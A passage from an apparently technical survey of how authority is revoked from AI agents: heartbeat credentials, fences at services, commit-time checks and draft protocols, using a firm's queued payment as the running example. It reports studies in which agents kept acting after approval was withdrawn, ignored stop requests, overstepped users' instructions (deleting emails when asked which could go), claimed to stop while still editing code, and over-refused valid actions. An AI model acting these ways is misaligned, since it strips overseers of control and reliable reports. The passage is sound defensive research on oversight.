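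Giving gateways a second route for updates can take fewer messages than checking every request. Liu and colleagues simulated 1,000 gateways, 20% of which lost their normal updates. Checking every request, and refusing it if the check couldn't be completed, blocked 20% of legitimate work and took 600 messages per gateway. Sending updates directly, with a second route to repair missed ones, blocked no legitimate work and took about eight messages per gateway. But if the second route also fails, the gateway must still choose between refusing legitimate requests and accepting requests whose authority may have been revoked.

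Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, moves the need for a connection from the gateway to the agent. A parent agent signs a short message, the heartbeat, every ten seconds. Its child must attach a recent one to each request, and the gateway refuses any older than 30 seconds. The gateway needs only a clock and the parent's public key, saved beforehand. When the operator stops the parent, the child's authority ends within

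30 + 10 + ε seconds,

where ε is the difference between the parent's clock and the gateway's.

In a test with five working agents, Deochake stopped their parent and counted the tool calls they made afterwards. With one-hour tokens, the agents made 175 calls in about 45 seconds of observation. With heartbeats, set to a shorter limit for this test, they made 48 in 12 seconds and then none. Both groups made about four calls a second, so the difference came entirely from how long the credentials lasted. At that rate, the one-hour tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls. Deochake's headline figure of a 90-fold improvement compares 40 seconds with one hour, and the improvement over a five-minute certificate is 7.5-fold.

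The gateway can't distinguish a child that has lost contact with its parent from one whose parent has stopped, so it refuses both. Deochake estimates that this would block 0.15% of legitimate requests if one heartbeat in ten went missing. That estimate assumes the losses are scattered. In a real outage, heartbeats are lost together, and the gateway would refuse everything after 30 or 40 seconds. A gateway whose clock is 30 seconds behind can accept requests for up to 70 seconds after the parent stops, and the guarantee fails if the clock error is larger.

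The scheme is also better at stopping a whole family of agents than at stopping one. To cut off a single child, the parent stops sending it heartbeats. But in Deochake's algorithm every child uses the same heartbeat, so the excluded agent could get a copy from a sibling. Some versions of the scheme have siblings pass heartbeats along. To stop C alone, planner A would have to make each heartbeat valid only for the child it names, or ban C separately.

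A gateway can work offline within a small allowance, which is a compromise between failing open and failing closed. Under Parakhin's action limit, an agent can continue while the issuing service is unreachable, but only until its current credential runs out. If the firm had eight gateways, each could hold an offline allowance of six actions for C, allowing 48 in total. Giving each gateway the full 50 would allow 400. For payments, the ledger could set aside ten of C's 100 units for one gateway to use during an outage, with a time limit of a few hours. The gateway could then still pay small, urgent bills, and a thief who cut the connection would gain at most ten units.

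## Work already under way when authority ends

At 9:57, the shared agent C asks the gateway to pay a supplier 40 units under G3, its grant from planner A. The gateway finds G3 valid and passes the payment to the bank, which queues it for the 10:15 run. At 10:00, the firm ends A's authority, and G3 ends with it. An operator then cancels C's task, ends C's process and revokes C's token. All three commands succeed, but the bank still pays the supplier at 10:15 because none of them cancels the queued payment.

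In this example, the payment went out because none of the three commands applied to the bank's queue, even though the revocation reached every gateway and nobody ignored an order.

### What the three commands stop

A cancellation is a request to whoever is running a task to stop, and a revocation withdraws the authority behind the task. The firm needs both, because after a cancellation alone C would still have the authority to start the task again, and after a revocation alone C could go on working towards a payment it may no longer make.

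A request to cancel work can also fail to stop it. *Airlock* (2026) compares the stop controls in current agent software. A2A, a protocol that agents use to give each other tasks, attempts a cancellation, "but success is not guaranteed". Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, the receiver of a cancellation request "is not obligated to actually stop the work".

Ending C's process stops only what runs inside it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that helper agents can keep running, unseen, after the agent that launched them has ended. A tool call can also outlast the run that made it. *Stop Means Stop* found cases in several agent frameworks where an effect occurred after the framework had reported a cancellation or a timeout.

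Revoking the token makes the gateway refuse C's next request, but the bank has no reason to check the token again. Zhou and Zhang point out that stopping a submitted request from taking effect requires the cooperation of the service that carries it out. Watching for further payments might not reveal the problem. An observation period like the one in stage C5 of Liu and colleagues would show nothing wrong if it ended at 10:10.

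### The last point where something can stop an effect

*When Does Authorization End?* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) defines an effect's "effect frontier" as the last point at which anything can still prevent it. For C's payment, that point is the bank's run at 10:15, not the gateway's check at 9:57. A revocation between those times can block every new use of G3 without stopping the payment.

Santos-Grueiro found the same gap in three widely used systems. In Kubernetes, which manages programs across groups of servers, he paused a request to store a configuration object just after the permission check, then deleted the permission. Kubernetes refused a new request but stored the object when the old one resumed. In NATS, a messaging system, he emptied a message store while a program was handling one of its messages. The counters for stored and pending messages all read zero, but the program still published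 its result. In Kafka, which stores streams of records, an earlier request wrote its record after the system had reported the permission deleted.

| System | Forbidden effects before repair | Repair | Forbidden effects after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kubernetes | 30 of 30 trials | Check the permission again later in the process | 0 of 30 |
| NATS | 30 of 30 | Wait for the program to finish before reporting success | 0 of 30 |
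| Kafka | 10 of 10 | Block new requests and wait for earlier ones | 0 of 10 |

Santos-Grueiro first tried to repair Kafka by waiting until every server had applied the deletion. That wasn't enough, because a request that had already passed its permission check could still write. The model behind this repair was accurate up to that check but left out the steps after it.

A repair that adds a second check blocks work started before the revocation, whereas one that waits lets that work finish but delays the report that the revocation is complete. If an earlier request stalls, the report can be delayed indefinitely. In Kafka, the full repair reduced throughput by 19% at one load and 15% at a higher one, though the extra wait was usually about 19 milliseconds once the servers' records were current. In Kubernetes, the second check still leaves a small gap because checking and storing are separate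 steps. Santos-Grueiro chose the cases for their variety, so they don't show how common such gaps are.

### Retiring one planner's authority

An agent's unfinished work can be spread over several services, each with its own queue and log. In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang design a protocol that retires one root's authority across all of them. In the running example, the firm is the root for both planners. To retire A alone, it would register A and B as separate roots for this purpose. The protocol then has five steps:

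1. A central ledger moves A to a new epoch. In the same transaction, it saves a list of the services to check and of the messages sent under A's authority. From then on, nobody can issue, widen or delegate a grant under the old epoch.
2. The ledger finds everything that relies on A's old authority, including tasks, tokens, timers, queued messages and reservations.
3. Each service that can cause an effect installs a fence, which refuses further attempts under the old authority.
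4. Each service accounts for its share of the listed work. An item may have ended, expired, taken effect before the fence, or moved to other support.
5. The services sign reports of what they found, and a checker combines them.

The first step doesn't stop C's payment, because it prevents only new grants. If the bank installs its fence at 10:05, it will refuse the payment at 10:15. If it installs the fence at 10:20, the payment will already have gone out, and the bank must issue a receipt for it. Let bₚ be the fence at service p, and let k be any effect that p accepted under the retired authority. The protocol requires

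k <ₚ bₚ,

where <ₚ means "earlier in p's own log". The receipt must name the payment and its place in that log. Nobody has to compare the bank's clock with the firm's, so the two can't disagree about whether a payment came before or after the revocation.

### Two empty queues

Suppose the gateway had sent the payment at 9:59:59 and a slow network had delivered it to the bank at 10:00:03. If the gateway and the bank had both checked their queues at 10:00:01, each would have correctly reported an empty queue while the payment was still in transit.

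Zhu and Wang therefore give every message between services a unique number. When the ledger retires A's epoch, it fixes the list T of messages already sent under A's authority. Let S be the messages that senders report, and R the messages whose fate somebody has reported. The protocol treats the connections between services as settled only if

S = T = R.

A message can be accepted, be refused by a fence, or expire under a deadline that a service enforces. If it is accepted, the work moves onto the receiver's list, where it still needs an outcome. In the example, until the bank receives or refuses the payment, it is in S and T but not in R, so the checker won't report that A's authority has ended.

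Comparing totals wouldn't be enough, because they would still match if one message went missing and the bank counted another twice. Fixing T at the start also prevents C from adding a new message later and claiming it had been in transit all along.

### Moving shared work to other support

C can keep working for B but must not use B's grant to authorise A's payment. The protocol therefore records, for each task, which sets of roots would be enough to authorise it and which set it is using.

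| Rule for C | Sufficient sets | Left after A retires |
|---|---|---|
| Either planner is enough | {A}, {B} | {B} |
| Both planners must agree | {A, B} | None |
| Two of the three planners A, B and E | {A, B}, {A, E}, {B, E} | {B, E} |

A task that uses {A} has to switch to {B} in one indivisible step, rather than falling back on it automatically. The step repeats the permission check under B's current authority, leaves the payee and amount unchanged, and produces a single-use receipt. Editing the task's label from A to B has no effect, and a set that still contains A doesn't qualify. D doesn't inherit C's switch and needs its own.

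The switch doesn't establish that B wants the payment made, so the firm still needs B's signature on the invoice or something similar.

### Finished, not finished or cannot tell

The checker gives one of three results. The retirement is finished if every service has reported, every fence is in place and every item on the lists has an acceptable outcome. It is unfinished if the reports show something that could still act under A's authority, such as a live timer or an unsettled message. The result is undetermined if the reports show nothing of that kind but some evidence is missing or contradictory. Waiting longer never changes an unfinished or undetermined result to finished.

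The third result is needed for services such as a bank that offers no way to look up or block a payment. The firm can't tell whether such a bank has dropped C's payment or is still holding it, so it can't justify recording either "finished" or "not finished". The distinction also matters because the next step differs. Somebody has to switch off a timer the firm knows about, but if a service gives no information, somebody has to get evidence from it or cut it off.

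"Finished" here means only that A's old authority can't cause anything further at the listed services. C may still be working on B's invoices, and A's payment may have gone out before the bank's fence.

Zhu and Wang tested a prototype on 17 cases whose correct outcomes they had set beforehand, and it matched all 17. The main comparison used a worker process that had already scheduled an effect. The worker acknowledged a cancellation and then tried to carry out the effect anyway:

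| Action taken | Late effects accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | 2 of 2 |
| Cancellation and a new epoch | 1 of 1 |
| Cancellation, a new epoch and a fence | 0 of 2 |

The fence also held after a restart, and against a process that had loaded its records before the epoch changed. Other cases covered a switch from one root to another, an unfinished message and a service that couldn't supply evidence. A separately written checker agreed with all 17 results. Zhu and Wang then altered 44 records of these runs and recalculated the digests to hide the changes. The checker rejected all 44, so it must have checked the meaning of the records as well as their digests.

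These tests show that the prototype follows its own rules. They provide little evidence about how it would work with a real bank, because every "effect" was an entry in a local file and the prototype contacted no outside service. The tests cover most situations with only one or two cases. The claim that the protocol works across many services depends on a proof, which assumes that the list of services is complete and that every route to an effect passes through a fence.

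The most serious limit is a service that the firm can neither query nor block, because the result may then stay at "cannot tell" forever. Zhou and Zhang distinguish three abilities that a service may have: cancelling a submitted request, recognising a repeated one, and reporting whether a request went through. Recognising repeats makes it safe to try again but doesn't reveal what happened the first time. The firm should find out which of these abilities its bank offers before letting C queue payments there. If the bank can at least enforce a deadline, such as discarding any payment not sent by 10:30, the uncertainty won't last indefinitely.

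### Stopping, finishing, handing over or compensating

When an agent's authority ends, someone still has to decide what should happen to its unfinished tasks. In *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet*, a draft for the IETF, Park and Siddique (2026) would require every protocol to define the effect of a revocation separately for proposed, accepted, executing and completed tasks, but they don't say what the effect should be.

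While the payment is in the queue, the firm can abort it, let it complete, or hand it over to someone else. Aborting is simplest if the bank can confirm it has removed the payment. If the bank can't, the 40 units should stay reserved. But reserving them for months blocks useful work, so someone at the firm needs the authority to investigate and close the case.

If the payment is allowed to complete, it should be exactly the payment the gateway approved. Santos-Grueiro shows how this can go wrong on GitHub, a service for storing and reviewing code. A program approved one version of a code change, but the tool it used to merge the change had no way to specify that version. When the code changed after the review, the tool merged the new version. GitHub's own interface lets a caller specify the approved version, and it rejected the merge in all 25 trials where the code had changed. A queued payment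 should similarly be tied to the approved supplier, account and amount.

In a handover, the new agent takes over the task but not the old agent's authority. *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) includes a test case for this, in which an agent has lost its grant, its successor has no grant yet, and a commitment the first agent made is still outstanding. The system must refuse the successor's action until somebody authorises it, but keep the commitment on record.

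After the bank has paid, the firm can only compensate, for example by asking for a refund. Database designers developed this approach for long transactions, which they divide into steps, each with a compensating action. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) applies it to AI agents and warns against relying on a language model to work out the compensating action, because the model may invent one. The firm would do better to list the compensating actions in advance.

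Compensation is weaker than reversal. *POLAR* (2026) gives the definition from planning theory, in which an action a is reversible if some later sequence of actions π restores the state s that came before it:

π(a(s)) = s.

A refund rarely meets this test, because bank fees may remain and the supplier may already have shipped the goods. A refund can also interfere with other agents' work. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) raises this problem for compensation in general. For example, if B's agent has already deducted the overpayment from the supplier's next invoice, a refund would return the money twice.

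Revocation makes compensation harder still, because an agent needs authority to compensate. *Agent libOS* (2026) treats any compensating action as a separate operation that needs its own authorisation, and *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) adds that the compensating action can also fail. If C was the only agent allowed to ask for refunds, revoking its authority removes the means of correcting its mistakes. A grant could therefore name someone else who may compensate for actions taken under it. *Always-On Agents* found no work that measured how well a system reverses tool effects after the authority for them has lapsed.

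Some effects can't be compensated. If C has emailed a confidential price list to a competitor, a refund doesn't help, and asking the competitor to delete the message may not either. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture* proposes sorting actions in advance into those that can be compensated fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. The firm can also delay such actions. If the mail service holds outgoing messages for ten minutes, revoking C's authority within that time can still stop them.

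### Should the firm honour earlier commitments?

C had valid authority when it submitted the payment at 9:57, and the supplier may have shipped goods because of it. In agency law, ending an agent's authority doesn't undo the contracts it made while it had that authority. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* describes another design, AID-Guard, that handles submitted requests similarly. When a revocation comes after a request has been durably submitted, AID-Guard keeps the request on record until the result is known, rather than treating it as cancelled.

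On the other hand, the firm may have ended A's authority because somebody stole A's key. In that case, the firm most wants to stop the payments queued in the last few minutes. A thief who expects to be caught could queue as many payments as possible beforehand, and a rule that honoured them all would reward this. Even without a thief, honouring a payment scheduled for next month would keep A's old authority in use until then.

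Both arguments are easier to satisfy if the firm separates the debt from the authority to pay it. If the firm owes the supplier 40 units, it still owes them after the bank's fence blocks C's payment. B or the firm can check the invoice and pay it under a current grant. This takes time, and a firm with a thousand routine payments queued wouldn't want to approve each one, but it could issue a single grant that lists them all. An agent could still finish any closing steps listed in its original grant.

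For C's payment, the firm could meet Park and Siddique's requirement with these rules:

| State of the payment | A has moved to other work | Somebody stole A's key |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed: C has drafted it | Drop it unless B adopts it | Drop it |
| Accepted: the bank has queued it | Hold it until B or the firm adopts it | Remove it, then check whether the firm owes the money |
| Executing: nobody knows the outcome | Ask the bank and keep 40 units reserved | Ask the bank to stop it and keep 40 units reserved |
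| Completed: the bank has paid | Leave it | Check the invoice and seek a refund if it was false |

The second row depends on whether the bank can hold or remove a queued payment. If it can do neither, the firm could keep payments in its own queue until shortly before each run, so its gateway can recheck A's authority before the bank receives them.

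## Whether AI agents act on changes in their authority

The bank's fence and the gateway's checks both work from outside the shared agent C. It would take less effort to tell C that G3 has ended and rely on it to stop, request a new grant or switch to other permitted work. In tests from 2026, the stronger models usually obeyed a clear notice that reached them in time, but most of them seldom checked for changes they had not been told about.

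### When an approval changes mid-task

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) gave five models 18 tasks that each ended in a lasting change to stored data. The instructions allowed the change only while the agent's approval and the conditions behind it still held. In clean runs, they held throughout. In the other runs, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of its conditions as soon as the agent finished its first preparation or write.

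The agent then received no signal, received a factual notice with the result of its preparation, or had a status tool that it could query at any time. Each version ran once on an ordinary service and once on a service that checked authority again at the moment of the change. Each model therefore had 288 runs. On the ordinary service, the agents completed these tasks without authority:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
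|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

Fable's totals are smaller because Anthropic's interface blocked 107 of its 288 runs under a cybersecurity rule, so its results cover a selected set of tasks.

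In 22 of the 36 silent runs, the agents could not have detected the change, because the owner had withdrawn the approval or cancelled the work and none of the agent's tools showed this. Each model except Fable completed 15 to 21 of those 22 tasks. In the other 14 runs, the agent's ordinary reading tools would have revealed the change, but the same models completed 8 to 13 of the tasks without authority.

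To test whether the notice caused the improvement, Santos-Grueiro compared pairs of runs in which a model had behaved identically until its authority changed. The notice reduced Sonnet's unauthorised completions from 29 to none in 34 pairs, and GPT-5.6 Sol's from 17 to none in 20. The notice came too late in 12 of Qwen's 15 violations, because Qwen had sent the final change together with the preparation. The status tool helped only agents that used it. GPT-5.6 Sol queried it after the change in authority in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet in 12 and Qwen in none.

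On the service with the final check, no unauthorised change took effect, which the design guarantees because the check and the scoring apply the same rule. In 42 of each model's 108 runs with a change, the agent could still finish properly, for example by reading the new version of a record or waiting for an unfinished step. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 30 of them, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in nine. Fable's provider had refused the other 13, so Fable finished properly every time it was allowed to answer. Sonnet had obeyed every notice but often failed to find the permitted route, so obeying a notice and finding another way to finish seem to be separate abilities.

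In the remaining 66 runs, the owner had withdrawn the authority without a replacement, and the agent had to stop. The service would have blocked the change whatever the agent believed, so these runs don't show whether the agent understood that its authority had been withdrawn.

A smaller test with coding agents did offer a replacement. The agents had to fix a bug and publish the result to a production site, and their instructions told them to use a separately approved staging site if they lost approval for production. The owner silently revoked that approval. When the service didn't check whether the agents still had approval, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet published to production in all 12 runs. When it did check, they moved to the staging site in 11 runs and stopped in the other. This shows that they can follow a fallback named in their instructions, which is easier than finding one themselves.

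Ordinary measures of success can miss such violations. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, a standard test of agents, the owner revoked permission as the agent was about to change an account. All the models except Qwen still made the change every time, and they received full marks under the official scoring.

### Checking at the moment of commitment

An agent can't act on a change in its authority if its model isn't consulted after the change. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can hold an agent's proposed action until a person approves it, and then carries it out without consulting the model again. Santos-Grueiro changed the facts the approval depended on during that wait. LangChain carried out all 28 actions that were no longer authorized, while an added check blocked all 28 in matching runs.

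The remedy in both cases is commit-time authorization, which means checking authority in the same indivisible step that makes an effect permanent. For a payment, the check looks for one complete justification J. It must include a live grant, conditions that still hold, finished prerequisites, an exact match with the requested payment, and a task that nobody has cancelled. If s stands for any of these requirements, the rule is

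∃J ∀s: J satisfies s,

or "there is one justification that satisfies every requirement". A careless gateway might instead test

∀s ∃J: J satisfies s,

which lets different justifications satisfy different requirements. Suppose A approves version 7 of an invoice for 40 units. The supplier issues version 8, for the same amount but fewer goods. B approves version 8 and then withdraws. A's approval is live but concerns the old version, and B's concerns the current version but has ended. The careless gateway would find a live approval and an approval of the current version, and would pay for an order that nobody currently approves. Under the correct rule it refuses, though it would still pay if either planner gave a complete approval.

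When one service holds the approvals and another makes the payments, they can't always check an approval and make the payment in a single step. In that case, the approval service can issue a single-use reservation for the exact payment. If the reservation lasts τ seconds and each service's clock is within ε seconds of the true time, the payment can go through up to τ + 2ε seconds after the reservation is issued, even if the owner revokes the approval in between. In the prototype, the more elaborate check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

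Computer-checked proofs show that every effect that passes this check has a complete justification. The proofs assume that the policy lists every relevant fact and that no effect can bypass the check.

### Removing a permission when its purpose ends

A system can also withdraw permissions before an agent has a chance to misuse them. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, describes PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools. In the main example, an agent adds a timeout setting to one file and needs brief access to a second:

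1. The agent asks for the second file. PORTICO agrees only if a contract written beforehand allows it.
2. PORTICO creates a temporary handle, a reference tied to that file, the permitted operations and a numbered epoch. The handle appears among the agent's options on its next turn.
3. The agent reads and edits the file through the handle.
4. A trusted event, such as a passed test that the monitor itself ran, closes the grant. The agent's own statement that it has finished doesn't count.
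5. The handle disappears from the options, and PORTICO refuses it if the agent tries it again.

The agent may remember the file's name, but the name alone gives no access.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same turns but never removed them. Both versions completed all ten runs and made the same decisions until the subtask ended. When the agent later tried to reread a file, PORTICO refused in all ten runs and the other version allowed it in all ten.

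The versions differed only in the removal, so it must explain the result. But each version's rules already determine its outcome, so the ten runs confirm that the program works and don't measure how often agents reuse old permissions or how much damage they do. In six further cases, a model received a planted instruction to reuse an expired handle, for example to change a file or contact an outside server. All six actions took effect without removal and none did under PORTICO.

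A third version showed the agent a broad menu of actions but refused expired handles when the agent tried to use them. It also blocked all six, so the protection comes from the refusal. Hiding options reduced the number of blocked attempts at forbidden actions from 84 to 67 in one group of tasks but increased it from 39 to 48 in another.

Removing permissions during a task can prevent agents from finishing it. In tests on real software projects, agents completed 31 of 42 runs under PORTICO and all 42 when permissions lasted for the whole task. Some grants ended too early or couldn't be renewed, and some agents didn't ask for new ones.

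### Notices and requests to stop

Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested whether agents with working credentials would withdraw when the only barrier was a server notice prohibiting automated access. The four models that reliably registered the notice withdrew in 55% to 100% of runs. In an earlier, smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead in four out of five runs when its instructions included a statement that the owner had authorised the task. That may have been the right choice, but the agent had only two conflicting texts to base it on, whereas a gateway can check the record.

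Asking agents to stop mid-task worked less well. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini carried on in all 40 runs, including 20 in which they acknowledged the request. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20. These models are old by December 2026, so their results are weak evidence about current agents. In a further test of six models, agents stopped themselves in 23% of runs, and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest, stopped in at most five of 20. A program that ended the agent's loop when it detected the stop message succeeded in all 120 runs, which its design guaranteed.

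In the approval study, by contrast, Sonnet 5.5 responded correctly to every notice. Newer training may explain some of the difference. Another likely reason is that the agents in that study had instructions saying that a lost approval ruled out the change, while Munirathinam's agents received the stop message without any such rule. The firm should therefore put the rule in C's standing instructions before it sends C any notice. Even then, a user's change of plan can be hard to follow. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) found that six strong models still had trouble when users added to, revised or retracted requests during long web tasks.

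### Staying within the original instructions

An agent can also exceed its authority when that authority hasn't changed. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from 44 documented cases of overstepping. In one of their examples, a user asks which emails could be deleted, and the agent deletes some. The test environment did not block the forbidden action, so that staying within bounds depended on the agent.

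Four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, overstepped in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The tasks came from known failures, so this rate doesn't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use. Overall, the rate was about the same at low reasoning effort (19.3%) as at high (19.1%). In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when they met planted malicious instructions (17.6%), so a firm that trains C only to resist attackers would miss much of the problem.

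Agents consulted the user before finishing in only 32% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs, compared with 21.6% of the rest. Asking may help, but agents that ask may also be more careful in other ways. The simulated user also answered every question and refused anything outside the original authority, which a busy manager might not do.

### How much the agent needs to understand

For payments through the gateway, C doesn't seem to need to know why a payment is refused, as long as the gateway refuses every payment that lacks current authority. *Stop Means Stop* supports this. Enforcing stops at the point where tools act closed every measured gap for effects that pass through that point. In Choi and colleagues' tests, an outside record also blocked the unauthorised actions that models attempted.

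It doesn't cover C's promises to suppliers, because a gateway can't easily judge every sentence C writes. Refusal also leaves the work undone. Some refused agents give up early, as in Liu and colleagues' test with GPT-4.1 mini, and others keep trying. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) studied coding agents that faced obstacles they couldn't remove. The system cut off 1,454 runs, nearly always at the 80-step limit. That fell to 286 when agents had a tool for handing the problem to a person and an instruction about using it.

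Encouraging agents to stop can make them stop too often. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on multi-stage analysis tasks. When told that a justified stop counted as finishing, the model stopped correctly in 79% of the cases that called for it, up from 23%, but continued correctly in only 67% of the others, down from 82%. GPT-5.6 Sol also stopped too often in one of Santos-Grueiro's simpler tests, where it could only commit or abort. It went ahead with just four of 215 actions marked invalid, but rejected all 54 valid ones. If C also rejected valid actions, A's withdrawal could leave B's invoices unpaid.

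The firm also cannot rely on C's statement that it has stopped. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested coding agents that users repeatedly asked to restructure a program. Claude Opus 4.8 still edited the code in 24% of the turns in which it said it was stopping, and GPT-5.5 did so in 4%.

The gateway should therefore enforce the limit and give C enough information to continue properly, which a bare "access denied" doesn't do. A better refusal would be "G3 has ended. You may still pay B's invoices under G4. Ask B whether to adopt this one." The message also has to be true. In one test in *Anatomy of an Agent Harness*, an interrupted command returned "aborted before completion" but kept running for about 30 seconds and finished. If C believed a message like that about a payment, it could ask B to adopt the invoice and pay it a second time.

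## How published protocols settle the hard cases

A gateway's rules must keep G4 in force after G3 ends for the gateway to confirm to the shared agent C that it may still pay B's invoices. The firm could write such a rule for its own gateway, but the bank and D's employer would also have to know the rule. Several published protocols offer rules that all three could follow, though the rules differ and most of the protocols are early drafts.

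### Which texts are standards

Of the protocols compared here, only OAuth token revocation is an IETF standard. The Global Token Revocation draft, a later proposal, would let a security tool ask a server to revoke all of one user's tokens. That suits cases where an account has been stolen, but if C worked under an employee's login, the request would log the employee out too. MCP and A2A are published industry specifications whose cancellation messages don't withdraw authority.

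Three more detailed proposals are individual drafts, which anyone may submit to the IETF. *Agent Passport System (APS)* (Pidlisnyi, 2026) specifies signed delegations that form a tree. *Multi-Agent Delegation in Sovereign Object Systems* (MAD) (Sato, 2026) covers teams of agents under a coordinating agent. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) has the user sign a receipt before an agent starts work. Such drafts last six months at most. Unless newer versions replace them, Sato's June draft expires on December 9, 2026, Nelson's June draft on December 15, 2026, and Pidlisnyi's July draft in January 2027.

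AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026) is one chapter of the project's own specification, which is still at version 0.1. In *Provable Authority*, Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026) write on behalf of their employer, ChainIT, and describe the Authority Protocol, the company's design for payments by people and agents. They give no test results.

Software can also lag behind a draft. Pidlisnyi reports that the released Agent Passport packages sign only four of the draft's seven kinds of limit and don't include the gateway that would enforce them.

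The standards bodies are still working on more basic questions. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) describes a joint session of two IETF working groups in San Francisco about OAuth's client identifiers. Flanagan notes that engineers haven't always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. Any rule for retiring C while C2 is running depends on that distinction.

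### Eight cases compared

The table applies four of the texts to the firm's agents. "Silent" means the text gives no rule, except for AEGIS, where it means only that the revocation chapter gives none. "Mandate" is MAD's term for a signed grant.

| Case | Agent Passport System | MAD | AEGIS | Authority Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A shared agent loses one grantor | C keeps B's grant; each payment must use a single chain | C keeps B's mandate; sessions under A's mandate end | C keeps any grant that doesn't come from A | Silent |
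| A parent agent is revoked | Everything below it ends; a signed record marks completion | All mandates below it end in one step | Everything below it ends, at any depth | No cascade; each use needs support in the firm's current record |
| A later grant overlaps an earlier one | Both stand, but one payment can't combine them | A reissued mandate ends the one it names; otherwise silent | Silent | An amendment links to the old grant; silent on separate grants |
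| Two versions are live | A new identifier inherits no grants; silent on retiring the old version | A planned rotation ends the old session before a new one continues its work | Silent, except on recovery after a kill switch | Versions share one agent identifier; silent on retiring the old version |
| The target is unclear | The order must name a delegation | The order must name a mandate | The order must name the target and its type | Silent |
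| Two parties revoke each other | Issuers revoke their own grants; otherwise silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| A gateway is offline | Unknown status never counts as valid | A person takes over if an agent doesn't confirm in time; silent on gateways | A kill switch must reach every gateway within 60 seconds | Recent saved status is enough, except for high-risk payments |
| A payment is already queued | The gateway rechecks before sending, then keeps the money reserved until the outcome is known | The agent stops and a person reviews the case | A payment still at the gateway fails; a completed request stands | The system asks the bank before any retry; silent on stopping the payment |

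No text has a rule for planners that revoke each other. Sato has one for deadlock, in which agents wait for resources that the others have locked. The coordinator suspends all of them, asks a person to decide, and ends their sessions if nobody answers in time. The firm could use that procedure for its two planners, A and B. In the Agent Passport System, A and B can't easily clash, because Pidlisnyi gives the power to revoke a delegation to its issuer, and the firm issued both G1 and G2.

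Three of the texts require the revoker to name the target, so the gateway doesn't have to guess. Somebody still has to work out which grant "stop the payments agent" refers to. A wrong guess is more serious in the Agent Passport System and AEGIS, where nobody can reinstate a revoked grant, and a planner that only needed a pause has to ask for a new one. Blackburn and colleagues do allow for suspensions in their record of each grant.

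AEGIS also has two timing rules that conflict. Under the first, a revoked grant cannot authorise any action that had not committed before the revocation. Under the second, each system publishes how long its revocations take to spread, which can be at most 60 seconds for a kill switch. If a gateway receives a kill switch after 40 seconds and has accepted a payment in the meantime, it breaks the first rule but meets the second. A disconnected gateway can meet the 60-second limit only by refusing requests on its own, which the chapter doesn't spell out. The chapter leaves revocation between organisations to a later version, so it has no complete rule yet for D, which another company runs.

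The Authority Protocol makes the offline allowance explicit. If t₀ is the time of the last signed status and t is now, a gateway may rely on that status while

t − t₀ ≤ min(L_risk, L_policy),

where L_risk is the longest delay allowed for a payment of that risk and L_policy is the firm's own limit. With limits of ten minutes and five, a status that is six minutes old isn't enough. A payment to a new supplier always needs a live check. This bounds how long a thief can use a revoked credential by cutting a gateway's connection, though the bound depends on somebody having rated the payment's risk correctly.

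Whether the queued payment stands depends more on the definition of "executed" than on the wording of the revocation rule. AEGIS treats an action as executed once the gateway has allowed it and the tool call has finished. A transfer waiting for the bank's 10:15 run already meets that definition, so it would stand even though no money has moved.

Sato sorts unfinished work into clean, partial and unknown. Work is partial if the agent has taken an irreversible step and hasn't finished. Partial and unknown work stops immediately and goes to a person, and nobody may reuse the affected records until that person has dealt with the case. C's transfer would count as partial if the task's designer had marked submission to the bank as irreversible. Designers also have to mark points where a task can stop safely. Without these points, every revocation of a running session counts as partial, and a firm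 with thousands of short tasks could send its staff far more cases than they can review.

In MAD, the reason for a revocation also determines who may let the work continue. After a planned rotation, a failure to respond or an operator's own order, the operator can issue a new mandate but must tell the person who made the original grant within a set time, five minutes by default. After an attempt to exceed the mandate's scope, only that person can issue a new mandate. The new mandate cannot be wider than the old one in either case. For C, this would separate a routine upgrade from a replacement for misconduct, and nobody would have to decide each time who is in charge.

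Nelson's protocol mainly checks whether the company operating an agent keeps to what the user signed, but some of its 15 checks are relevant to the same cases. Nelson puts revocation first. A receipt can carry a flag that makes an offline checker refuse it, but the flag is off by default, so whoever issues a receipt for payments has to set it. A receipt can also be tied to a measurement of the model, which prevents C2 from using C's receipt if C2 runs on a different model.

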